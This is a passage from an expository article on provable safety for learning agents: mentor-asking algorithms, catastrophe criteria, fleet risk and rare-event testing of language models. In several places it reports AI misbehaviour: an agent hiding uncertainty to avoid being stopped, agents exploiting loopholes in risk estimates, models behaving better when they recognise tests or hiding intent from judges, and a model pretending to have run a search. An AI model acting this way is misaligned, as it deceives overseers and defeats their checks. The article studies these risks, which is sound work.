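A computer can run Kosoy's algorithm, but it has to check every hypothesis at every step. If the robot is unsure about 30 independent yes-or-no facts about the building, it has about a billion hypotheses. The factor of N^(3/2) in the regret bound is then about 35 trillion.

The pessimistic agent is practical only with very simple sets of world-models, and no computer can run Ebtekar and Cohen's agent exactly. Limiting the latter to events that a computer can recognise quickly would make it computable but still very slow. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the probabilities and to search for cautious theories. They list the resulting errors as an open problem, partly because the agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit loopholes in the risk estimates.

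## Safety from asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that, unlike Kosoy's, keeps no list of possible environments. At each step it observes its situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do there. The agent never observes its payoffs (its chances of avoiding catastrophe), so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

A designer would like such an agent to become self-sufficient, so that the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, an agent whose requests become rare is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run, even if the mentor never causes one.

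### Why rare requests are not enough

Suppose the robot carries vases whose weights are uniformly random between 0 and 1, and that this range is divided into many equal sections. A separate coin toss for each section decides whether the gentle or the firm grip is right. The wrong grip is most dangerous in the middle of a section. At the edges both grips are perfectly safe, so the right grip can change from one section to the next without a sudden jump in danger.

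The mentor knows the right grip for every weight. When the robot asks, it learns the right grip for only one section. In a section where it has never asked, it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time.

The proof depends on the number of sections, f. The wrong grip adds a risk of L/(4f) on average, where L limits how fast the risk can change with weight. If there are only a few sections, the robot can ask about all of them. If there are as many sections as steps, the robot makes about T/2 mistakes, but each adds a risk of only L/(4T), so the total is about L/8 however long the run. Plaut and colleagues choose a number in between, √(QT), where Q is the expected number of requests. Most sections then never get a request, and the total regret is roughly

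T/2 × L/(4√(QT)) = (L/8) × √(T/Q).

This expression grows without limit if Q becomes a smaller and smaller share of T, but it stays constant if the robot asks on a fixed share of steps. Suppose L is 1 and the robot asks √T times. Over a million vases, it asks 1,000 times, there are about 31,600 sections, and the regret is about 4, which leaves a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Over 100 million vases, the regret is about 12.5 and the chance is 0.0004%.

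The weights in this example arrive at random, with nobody choosing them to trick the robot, and the danger of each grip never changes. But the mentor's rule has to be more complicated for longer runs, with about 31,600 sections for a million vases and a million sections for 100 million vases.

### Simple rules and similar situations

The first assumption that lets the agent succeed excludes such rules by requiring the mentor's policy to belong to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. A class with a finite Littlestone dimension, and so a finite mistake bound, is simple enough even if an adversary picks the situations.

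A class with a finite VC dimension also qualifies if the situations are random enough. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class includes every possible combination of actions. The class of cut-off weights has a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off assigns the firm grip to the lighter of two vases and the gentle grip to the heavier one. With enough randomness, an adversary can't pick exact weights, so it can't keep splitting the remaining range of cut-offs forever.

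The second assumption is "local generalization", which says that an action the mentor chose in one situation is probably also safe in a similar one. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation x, and let m be the mentor's policy. For any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Suppose L is 1 and the mentor used the gentle grip on a vase of weight 0.500. On a vase of weight 0.501, the gentle grip is then at most 0.1 percentage points riskier than the grip the mentor would choose there. Both grips must therefore be almost equally safe near the mentor's cut-off. The earlier prediction problems, in which the wrong grip always broke the vase, violate this assumption.

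Whether the assumption holds can depend on how one describes the situation. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, if a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe to ignore, a 3.1 mm spot of the same density and location probably is too. If the risk instead jumps at exactly 3 mm, a description that records size as a single number violates the assumption, and a better one would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent must be able to measure how far its present situation is from earlier ones, but it doesn't need to know such a description or the value of L.

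A simple mentor policy is not enough without local generalization. Suppose the weight scale again has many sections, but the firm grip is right in only one of them. The class of such policies has a finite VC dimension, and the weights still arrive at random. But every wrong grip now causes a catastrophe, even on a vase that weighs almost the same as one the robot has handled safely.

A robot that seldom asks will probably miss the special section. If it always uses the gentle grip when it doesn't ask, it fails when a vase from that section arrives. If it tries the firm grip without asking, it has almost certainly picked the wrong section. With at most 1,000 requests over a million vases, the proof gives a catastrophe probability of at least 83%. With 10,000 requests over 100 million vases, this lower bound is about 99%.

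### How the agent decides when to ask

With both assumptions in place, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that mostly follows a standard learner and asks for help in unfamiliar situations:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each policy in a finite set that approximates the known class. It picks one at random, favouring policies with high weights. This is a standard learning method called Hedge.
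2. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor, lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently, and switches to a policy that agrees with the mentor as well as possible.
3. It looks up the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took the action that the chosen policy now proposes.
4. If that situation is further away than a set threshold, the agent asks, copies the mentor and records the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

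The comparison in step 3 covers only situations where the mentor took the action the learner now proposes. Suppose the robot has handled hundreds of vases of about the same weight, and the mentor used the gentle grip on all those it was asked about. If the learner now proposes the firm grip, the robot has no example of the mentor using it on a similar vase, so it has to ask.

Hedge limits how often the agent mistakenly departs from the mentor's choice, and the distance check limits how much each mistake can add to the regret. The regret is at most the number of mistakes times L times the threshold, apart from a factor that depends on how safe the mentor is. As the planned horizon grows, the designer lowers the threshold faster than the number of mistakes rises, so this bound goes to zero.

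Let n be the number of dimensions, meaning how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T, and the number of requests is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table below gives the bounds for T = 1,000,000 steps, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor in the requests. The third column assumes that the mentor never causes a catastrophe.

| Dimensions | Regret | Lowest chance of avoiding catastrophe | Requests |
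|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 87% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 42% | 250,000 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 15% | 370,000 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 0.08% | 720,000 |

In one dimension, the robot asks for help on about 10% of steps in a run of a million. This share falls to about 3% for a billion steps and 1% for a trillion. The risk also falls, but only reaches 1% at about ten billion steps.

In ten dimensions, the guarantee for a million steps is useless, because the robot asks for help on most steps and may still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. In longer runs, the regret bound keeps rising until about 1.3 billion steps and drops below 1 only after more than 10^41 steps. The agent needs recorded examples close to almost every situation it might meet, and the number of examples required rises steeply with the number of dimensions.

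These figures leave out constants, but Plaut and colleagues also give a one-dimensional algorithm with explicit constants. It divides the weight scale into small intervals, asks about the first vase in each, and reuses the answer for later vases there. If many vases fall in an interval, the algorithm splits it in half and asks again in any half that has no answer yet. Mistakes can happen only in an interval that contains the mentor's cut-off, and the splitting keeps their risk small. With L = 1, a mentor who never causes a catastrophe and 20,000 starting intervals, the robot can handle a million vases with at most 100,000 requests and a total risk of at most 1%. This holds even if an adversary picks every weight.

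The main algorithm is also slow. Over a million steps in one dimension, it needs weights for up to 410,000 policies if the policy class has VC dimension 1. With VC dimension 10, the upper bound is about 10^56. Plaut and colleagues hope that faster methods from ordinary online learning will carry over.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu, Russell and Juan Liévano-Karim prove that an agent of this kind can also earn almost as much reward as its mentor. The environment is an MDP that may have traps and infinitely many states, and the agent is never reset. The proof uses three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

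Suppose a million vases arrive, the mentor uses one of 1,024 cut-off weights, and L is 1.

**Learning from occasional answers.** The first reduction starts with a learner that finds out the right answer at every step. The new learner asks at random on, say, 10% of steps and runs the original learner only on those steps. The halving algorithm makes at most ten mistakes when it always gets the answer, so the robot can discover at most ten. On average it discovers one in ten of its mistakes, so its expected number of mistakes is at most 100.

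**Limiting the risk from mistakes.** The second reduction adds the distance check. With a threshold of 0.0001, each of the 100 mistakes adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so if the mentor never causes a catastrophe, the robot's total risk is at most 1%. The robot asks for help about 100,000 times at random and, ignoring constants, about another 20,000 times in unfamiliar situations.

The third reduction applies the same algorithm, unchanged, to earning reward. If the agent's total regret for avoiding catastrophe over T steps is at most R, whatever counts as a catastrophe, then its regret for reward, measured from the start against the mentor, is at most (T + 1) × R. If R is 1%, the robot loses at most about 10,000 units of reward over a million steps. If R goes to zero as T grows, the average regret for reward per step also goes to zero.

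The third reduction works because the agent never sees its payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on which events count as catastrophes. The same guarantee therefore covers every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. A catastrophe can be missing a good state as well as entering a bad one. A robot that stays idle avoids breaking vases, but it fails this general test if the mentor would have gone to the lobby and "never reaching the lobby" counts as a catastrophe.

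The proof uses payoffs that reflect the chances of moving between states. It follows that, at any step and for any set of states, the agent's chance of being in the set is at most R below the mentor's. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the reward the agent loses by being in worse states, called the state-based regret, is at most R per step, or T × R in total. The agent loses at most R more over the whole run by choosing worse actions in those states.

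This argument needs local generalization for transitions between states as well as for rewards. A second version of the theorem drops the condition on rewards but adds the number of mistakes to the regret bound. In the example, this raises the bound only from 10,000 to 10,100.

High dimensions remain a problem for *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, whose final bounds on regret and requests for help both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) for T steps in n dimensions. For a million steps in ten dimensions, this is about 530,000, before constants and logarithmic factors. The paper suggests giving the agent a set of examples before it starts, so that it doesn't have to ask about every region itself.

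The regret bound for Kosoy's delegative agent grows with the number of states, but the agent can eventually outperform its mentor. Plaut's agent ignores its rewards and learns only to copy the mentor, so the theorem guarantees no more than the mentor's performance.

If no mentor is available, similarity can still help an agent that has a safe fallback. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, an undated research agenda by Plaut, describes an algorithm for Liaw and Plaut's agent, which can always abstain. The agent tries its trained policy only in situations close to familiar ones, and stops using it wherever the evidence shows a loss. The longer the planned horizon, the larger the region the agent is willing to explore. Its average regret goes to zero if rewards change gradually with distance and each situation is drawn independently from the same distribution.

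### Experiments with agents that ask

An early test used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right of the level. When the designers move it, the trained agent ignores it and runs to the right-hand wall. The agent has learned a goal that matched the intended goal only in training. Researchers call this "goal misgeneralization".

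In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask a mentor for help. The mentor was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. The researchers tested each method on 1,000 levels.

They began with five rules that had the agent ask for help when it seemed unsure which action to take. All five improved its results, even when it asked very rarely. But the agent mostly asked after it had already made its mistake, when it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there.

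They then tried Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns what ordinary inputs look like and flags those that differ. This worked better, but no better than asking for help at random with a fixed probability at each step. Random requests probably helped because some came early, before the agent had passed the coin.

To see how much room for improvement there was, Trinh and colleagues trained two systems on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than asking at random. The first, which received the game screen as input, asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second, which received only the original agent's internal representation of the screen, asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. This suggests that the agent's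 internal representation did not include the coin, which the agent had never needed to detect to succeed in training.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, of 23 methods in 19 environments drawn from grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot tasks. The agent could not practise with the mentor before the test. Each request carried a penalty, which ranged from very little to about the average reward for one action.

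No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several. Rules based on the agent's uncertainty about its action did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments. A system trained directly on the test conditions did much better than the available methods in ten environments, so better rules for asking clearly exist, but they are difficult to find in advance.

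To choose among the rules before the test, Danesh and colleagues trained a deliberately weakened copy of the agent and let the full agent act as its mentor in the training environment. They kept the rule that worked best for this pair. Methods chosen this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments.

Plaut summarises a 2026 follow-up on CoinRun by Czempin and colleagues, in which the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level after the agent first asks for help. Two simple rules did best. The first is to ask when the agent's most likely action has a low probability. The second is to ask with a fixed probability at every step, so an agent that has spent a long time on a level has probably handed over to the mentor. Deep SVDD and a method that uses several networks did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask.

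Plaut warns that the second rule succeeds only because the wrong goal in CoinRun is harmless. An agent that wastes time at the wall can still get help and collect the coin. If reaching the wall killed the character, help would come too late. The CoinRun agents also didn't learn from the mentor's demonstrations between levels, so these experiments test when an agent should ask for help but not whether it can become self-sufficient.

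**Language models that can stop.** In 2025, Bonagiri and colleagues tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks that required tools such as web browsing or coding. They told the models that they could quit a task, which is a form of abstaining rather than asking. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. According to Plaut, who worked on the study, the average scores changed as follows, compared with the usual instructions:

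| Instruction | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| You may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| You must quit in certain risky or unclear situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The gain in safety was larger for the Gemini, Claude and GPT models, at 0.64 on average. The experiment didn't include a prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the gain. The scores are also averages, so they don't show how often a model still did something irreparable.

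### Can a neural network recognise an unfamiliar situation?

The theorems assume that the agent measures distances perfectly. In the example with 1,024 cut-offs, the robot made up to 100 mistakes, and the distance check limited the chance of a catastrophe from each to 0.0001. If a faulty check let 1% of these mistakes happen in unfamiliar situations, and each of those caused a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes could be about 1 instead of at most 0.01.

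A detector can also react to the wrong differences. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) tests a system that sorts changes in a simulated robot into "normal" and two kinds of change it has seen before, a torso three or five times as heavy. The system then met four kinds of change it had not seen:

| Change | Share classed as normal | Average return without special adaptation |
|---|---|---|
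| Torso twice as heavy | 29.8% | 40 |
| Gear setting of 0.3 | 45.7% | 63 |
| Friction setting of 0.2 | 98.9% | 935 |
| Damping doubled | 99.6% | 976 |

The system classed the friction and damping changes as normal almost every time, which did little harm because the robot still performed well. But it classed the gear change as normal nearly half the time, even though the robot performed very badly with it. An agent that asked for help only when this system reported a change would often have carried on without it. A detector need only flag the differences that make the mentor's earlier choices unsafe.

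Language models give some reason for optimism. Plaut and coauthors tested 15 of them on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The probability a model assigned to its chosen answer helped predict whether the answer was right, more so in more capable models. In models trained to chat, an answer with a probability of 90% wasn't necessarily right 90% of the time, but an agent could still use the probability to decide when to ask for help, with a threshold set by experiment. However, a multiple-choice question has a known right answer and is over in one step, unlike a long task where a mistake may show up much later.

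It is still an open question whether standard detectors measure a kind of distance that satisfies local generalization. The CoinRun results show why they might not. Moving the coin changes far fewer pixels than changing the background, but only the coin matters for the task.

Better training can't entirely remove the need to ask for help. Plaut describes a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and then finds a vase in its way. The robot can't tell from its training whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or unimportant. Including vases in the training data would fix this case, but the robot would eventually meet another unfamiliar object.

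The robot must also have something safe to do while it waits for the mentor, and it must actually ask. The theorems cover agents with the rule for asking built in, but an agent with goals of its own might hide its uncertainty to avoid being stopped. Plaut agrees that the method wouldn't catch such an agent after deployment. He proposes using the method during training instead, to produce an agent that is unsure what its goal should be and therefore has a reason to ask.

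## What each criterion allows one to conclude

If an agent meets one criterion, most of the others don't follow. In the table, E[N] is the expected number of catastrophes, and regret means regret from the start.

| If the agent has | does it also have | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[N] ≤ δ | P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ? | Yes | N is at least 1 in every run with a catastrophe, so E[N] is at least P(N ≥ 1) |
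| P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ | E[N] ≤ δ? | No | In one run out of a hundred, a robot breaks a vase on each of 10,000 deliveries. P(N ≥ 1) is 1%, but E[N] is 100 |
| P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ | N ≤ B? | Only with probability 1 − δ | If that bad run never ends, N exceeds any B |
| N ≤ B | P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ? | Only if B = 0 | A robot that always breaks a vase on its first delivery, and never again, meets the bound with B = 1 |
| N ≤ B or P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ | Sublinear regret? | No | The robot that always takes the lift breaks nothing but loses 0.2 on every delivery |
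| N ≤ B, and no losses except from catastrophes | Sublinear regret? | Yes, if the cost of a catastrophe has a limit | The total loss is at most B times the largest cost |
| Sublinear regret | N ≤ B or P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ? | No | The robot that breaks a vase on every perfect-square delivery never stops |
| Subconstant regret | P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ over T steps? | Yes for large T, if the reference policy never causes a catastrophe and each one adds at least c to regret | E[N_T] is at most R_T / c, which falls below δ as T grows |

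The zero-catastrophe criterion limits the probability that a run has any catastrophes, but not how many it has if one occurs. A designer can limit the number by shutting the agent down permanently after its first catastrophe. The number of catastrophes, N, is then at most 1, so E[N] equals P(N ≥ 1). This works only if the judge notices the catastrophe at once and someone can stop the agent.

A bound on the count does limit how bad a run can get, though not how soon the catastrophes come.

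### A thousand robots for a year

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of the delivery robot, and each copy makes 1,000 decisions a day, such as which grip to use or how fast to take a corner. The fleet makes 365 million decisions a year. The company can choose among three guarantees, each covering the whole fleet for one year:

| Guarantee | Catastrophes it allows | Cost if each is a £100 vase |
|---|---|---|
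| 1% chance of any catastrophe | None with 99% probability, any number otherwise | Nothing with 99% probability, no limit otherwise |
| At most ten catastrophes | 10, or one per 36.5 million decisions | At most £1,000 |
| Square-root regret | About 19,000 on average, or one per 19,000 decisions | About £1.9 million on average |

The last row ignores constants and assumes that each catastrophe adds at least 1 to regret. The limit is 1,000 after the first day and rises by only about 26 on the last day. But because it applies only to the running total, a fleet that broke few vases before December could still break thousands that month.

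If the only danger is to vases, the company could reasonably accept any of these criteria. Square-root regret allows a loss of about £1,900 per robot, which may be small compared with what a robot earns in a year. The limit of ten is more useful for planning, because the company knows the largest possible bill in advance. Under the 1% guarantee, the company may spend more on answering requests for help than it saves on vases, and it could still face an unlimited bill in a bad year.

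If the catastrophe is a visitor's death, square-root regret would permit about 19,000 deaths and the bounded guarantee would permit ten. Neither could justify using the robots around people. The 1% guarantee might justify it, if the company compares it with the risk from human couriers and limits how many people the robots could harm in a bad year.

A limit on the number of catastrophes is useless for harms that would leave nobody to repair the damage, because the first catastrophe ends the run. Even a 1% risk per year may be far too high for such harms. If the company renews the guarantee every year for a century, the chance of a catastrophe can reach 63%. The designer has to choose δ for the whole period in which the system could do harm, and choose a smaller δ for worse harms.

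### Mentors who make mistakes

Suppose the fleet's guarantee is relative to a mentor who, in the robots' place, would have a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe on each decision. Over 365 million decisions, the mentor would have a 31% chance of at least one catastrophe, and a fleet with no regret against this mentor can have the same chance.

For a 1% chance of a catastrophe over the year, the mentor's risk per decision would have to be about one in 36 billion. Nobody could confirm this from a person's record, because even someone who made a decision every second of a forty-year career would make fewer than 300 million decisions.

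Cohen and Hutter's theorem exempts any catastrophe that the mentor causes when the agent defers. Suppose the fleet defers on one decision in a thousand, or 365,000 times a year, and the mentor has a one-in-a-million risk of causing a catastrophe each time. The chance that the mentor causes at least one catastrophe in a year is again 31%. The agent tends to defer when it is unsure, and those cases may be harder than average for the mentor too.

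Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists for some use of AI, they suggest that perhaps nobody should use AI for it.

### From one agent to a thousand

A proof that limits one agent's risk gives a weaker limit for a fleet. Suppose each of 1,000 robots is guaranteed to have at most a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. If each robot's risk is exactly 1% and failures are independent, the chance that at least one robot causes a catastrophe that year is 99.996%.

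Copies of the same software are unlikely to fail independently. If all 1,000 robots share one hidden fault, the chance of any catastrophe may stay at 1%, but every robot could then cause one. The expected number of robots that cause a catastrophe is ten whether or not the failures are independent. To keep the fleet's risk at 1% however the failures are linked, the designer needs to limit each robot's risk to 0.001%.

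A limit of ten catastrophes per robot likewise allows 10,000 across the fleet. For square-root regret, the result depends on whether the robots pool what they learn. A robot that learns only from its own 365,000 decisions has a bound of about 604, so 1,000 such robots have a combined bound of about 604,000. If the fleet learns as one agent, the bound is about 19,000, provided the theorem allows for copies that act at the same time.

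The copies also change one another's surroundings. A corridor that is safe for one robot may be dangerous with forty in it, so a proof that assumes a single robot in the building may no longer apply.

### Catastrophes the judge misses

A guarantee about N covers only what the judge finds. Let m be the probability that the year contains a real catastrophe and the judge finds none. The probability of a real catastrophe is then at most

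δ + m.

If δ is 1% and m is 2%, the company can claim only that the risk is at most 3%. Making the agent more cautious lowers δ but may leave m unchanged.

The correction is small if the judge's mistakes are random. A judge who has a 20% chance of missing each catastrophe still finds one or more in at least 80% of the years that contain any. If the chance that the judge finds a catastrophe in a year is at most 1%, the real risk is therefore at most 1% / 0.8, or 1.25%. If the judge never finds more than ten, the average real number is at most 12.5.

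Judges' mistakes are often systematic. A judge who can't recognise a certain kind of harm will miss every case of it. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor who monitors an agent may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, because the sequence is too complicated for the mentor ever to have stumbled into alone. Training can make the problem worse, since an agent penalised only for the catastrophes a judge finds has no incentive to avoid the others.

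AI judges have this weakness too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to decide which answers are harmful, and warns that a capable enough misaligned system could do harm that such a judge doesn't detect. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) points out that a grader often has to read a model's reasoning to detect deception, and that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent.

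### Three hundred years of testing

The company might prefer to test the robots instead of relying on proofs. If each decision has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of making n decisions in a row without one is about e^(−pn). To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below p, the test must be long enough that a system with risk p would have at most a 5% chance of passing. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, the robots must make about 3/p decisions without a catastrophe.

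For a 1% chance of catastrophe over the year, p is about one in 36 billion, so the test needs about 109 billion decisions without a catastrophe. The fleet would take about 300 years to make that many at 365 million a year. The company gets the same answer if it treats each year as one trial with a 1% risk, because 3/0.01 is 300. A test plan that tolerates one catastrophe needs about 470 years.

A single year without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of safety. A fleet that averages three catastrophes a year still has a 5% chance of having none in a given year. After one such year, the company can rule out only rates above three a year at 95% confidence, and at a rate of three a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the following year is 95%.

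The company could instead run 300,000 robots for one year, but this would expose people to the risk it wants to measure. A simulator would avoid that, but the result would be only as accurate as the simulation. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the policy stays the same. A robot that learns may behave differently next year, so its earlier decisions without a catastrophe are only partial evidence that it will be safe then. Tests also cover only the environments where they take place, not every environment in a class, as the zero-catastrophe criterion requires.

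Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, studied how anyone could show that software is extremely reliable. They examined testing, models of how reliability grows, redundant parts, and arguments from good engineering practice, and found that each ran into limits as the requirements became stricter. Twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they wrote that it was often impossible to show this before the system went into operation.

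Testing can be enough for a more modest target. The safety protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had a target of at most one failure per 10,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act). According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), showing with 99% confidence that the system meets this target takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests, if the tests are independent.

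A partial proof can shorten the test. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, calculate that testing alone needs three billion runs without a failure to show a failure risk below one in a billion. If a proof covers all but a thousandth of the inputs, weighted by how often they occur, the tester can draw every test from the uncovered inputs and needs only three million runs. A proof that covered 99.9% of the fleet's decisions would shorten the fleet's test from 300 years to about 109 days.

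The tester must know how often each input occurs in real use and be able to produce the uncovered inputs on demand. Ray and Thakkar's tool handles deterministic programs with whole-number inputs, which are a much easier case than a neural network controlling a robot in a crowded building.

Testing is better at refuting a guarantee than at confirming one. If the 1% guarantee is true, a catastrophe in the first year has at most a 1% chance of happening, so observing one is strong evidence against the guarantee. An eleventh catastrophe disproves the limit of ten, but no finite test can prove that limit, because the eleventh could happen after the test ends.

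A test can also quickly confirm that the current failure rate is moderately low. The fleet needs about 57,000 decisions without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 19,000, the average that square-root regret allows, and it makes that many decisions in under an hour and a half.

### Forecasts from small tests

According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), language models answer so many requests that events nobody saw during development should be expected to become prominent once the models are in use. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests.

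A model's answers are partly random, so a prompt that the model refuses nearly every time may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. It gives a tester useful information even when no harmful answer appears.

The more prompts a model receives, the riskier the worst of them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that if p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest of n prompts, −ln p shrinks roughly as a power of n. They estimate the exponent from the ten riskiest prompts in a test and extend the trend to larger n.

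For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability p of 0.0006% of getting a harmful answer, and for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts p is 0.25%. Then −ln p has fallen from 12 to 6, so it halves with each hundredfold increase in prompts. Halving it again gives a forecast of 3 for a million prompts, which means a 5% chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one.

This forecasting method was tested on Claude models from 2024, mostly with prompts asking how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

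They also forecast the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each prompt once, which corresponds to P(N ≥ 1). Their forecasts used 1,000 prompts to predict the risk in deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 prompts, and were typically off by a factor of about 20. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was off by a factor of about 300. A factor of 20 is good for such a difficult forecast, but it means that a forecast of 1% could reflect a true risk of 20% or 0.05%.

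Jones and colleagues checked the trend only for deployments up to about a thousand times as large as the test. Going from 1,000 tests to the fleet's 365 million decisions is a 365,000-fold increase. They expect the trend to continue at larger scales, but checking this would require millions or billions of prompts.

The forecasts also depend on the test prompts coming from the same distribution as the real ones, which may not hold if attackers adapt or people find new uses for the model. Because each forecast is fitted to only ten prompts, it is sensitive to which prompts are in the test. The method doesn't yet give a margin of error, so it can't establish with a stated confidence that a risk is below δ. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful text, which takes little compute but leaves out other answers that would do the same harm.

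Angell and colleagues use fewer samples to estimate the risk of a single prompt. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the difference in how likely the two models are to give each answer. Suppose half of the copy's answers are harmful and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those harmful answers. The estimated risk for the original is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

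This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. The same reduction would shorten the fleet's 300 years to between 15 and 30. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

Their results show that a small test can greatly understate risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers sampled one answer to each, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Small changes in wording also mattered. For Phi-4, the riskiest of 25 rewordings of one request raised the estimated risk from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A test set that includes the original wording but not the riskier one would miss nearly all of that risk.

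*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare, unwanted behaviour by breaking it into stages. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that come closest to the behaviour, varies them, and repeats. If one prompt in ten passes at each of five stages, the estimated probability is one in 100,000. The method can work with as few as 200 evaluations and needs no access to the model's internals. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

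The fleet's target of one in 36 billion is stricter than those in most of this research. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and describes even these as too small to estimate by ordinary sampling.

To make their tests resemble real use as closely as possible, Williams and colleagues take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write its own. This also makes the test harder for the model to recognise. A detector based on GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of the replayed ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the 3/p rule fails because the clean trials don't represent its normal behaviour.

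Forecasts for OpenAI's GPT-5 series covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour and were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates measured later. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

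Simulations can still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it does is about 10%. They set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of conversations. At a rate just below that, the fleet could cause nearly 11,000 catastrophes a year.
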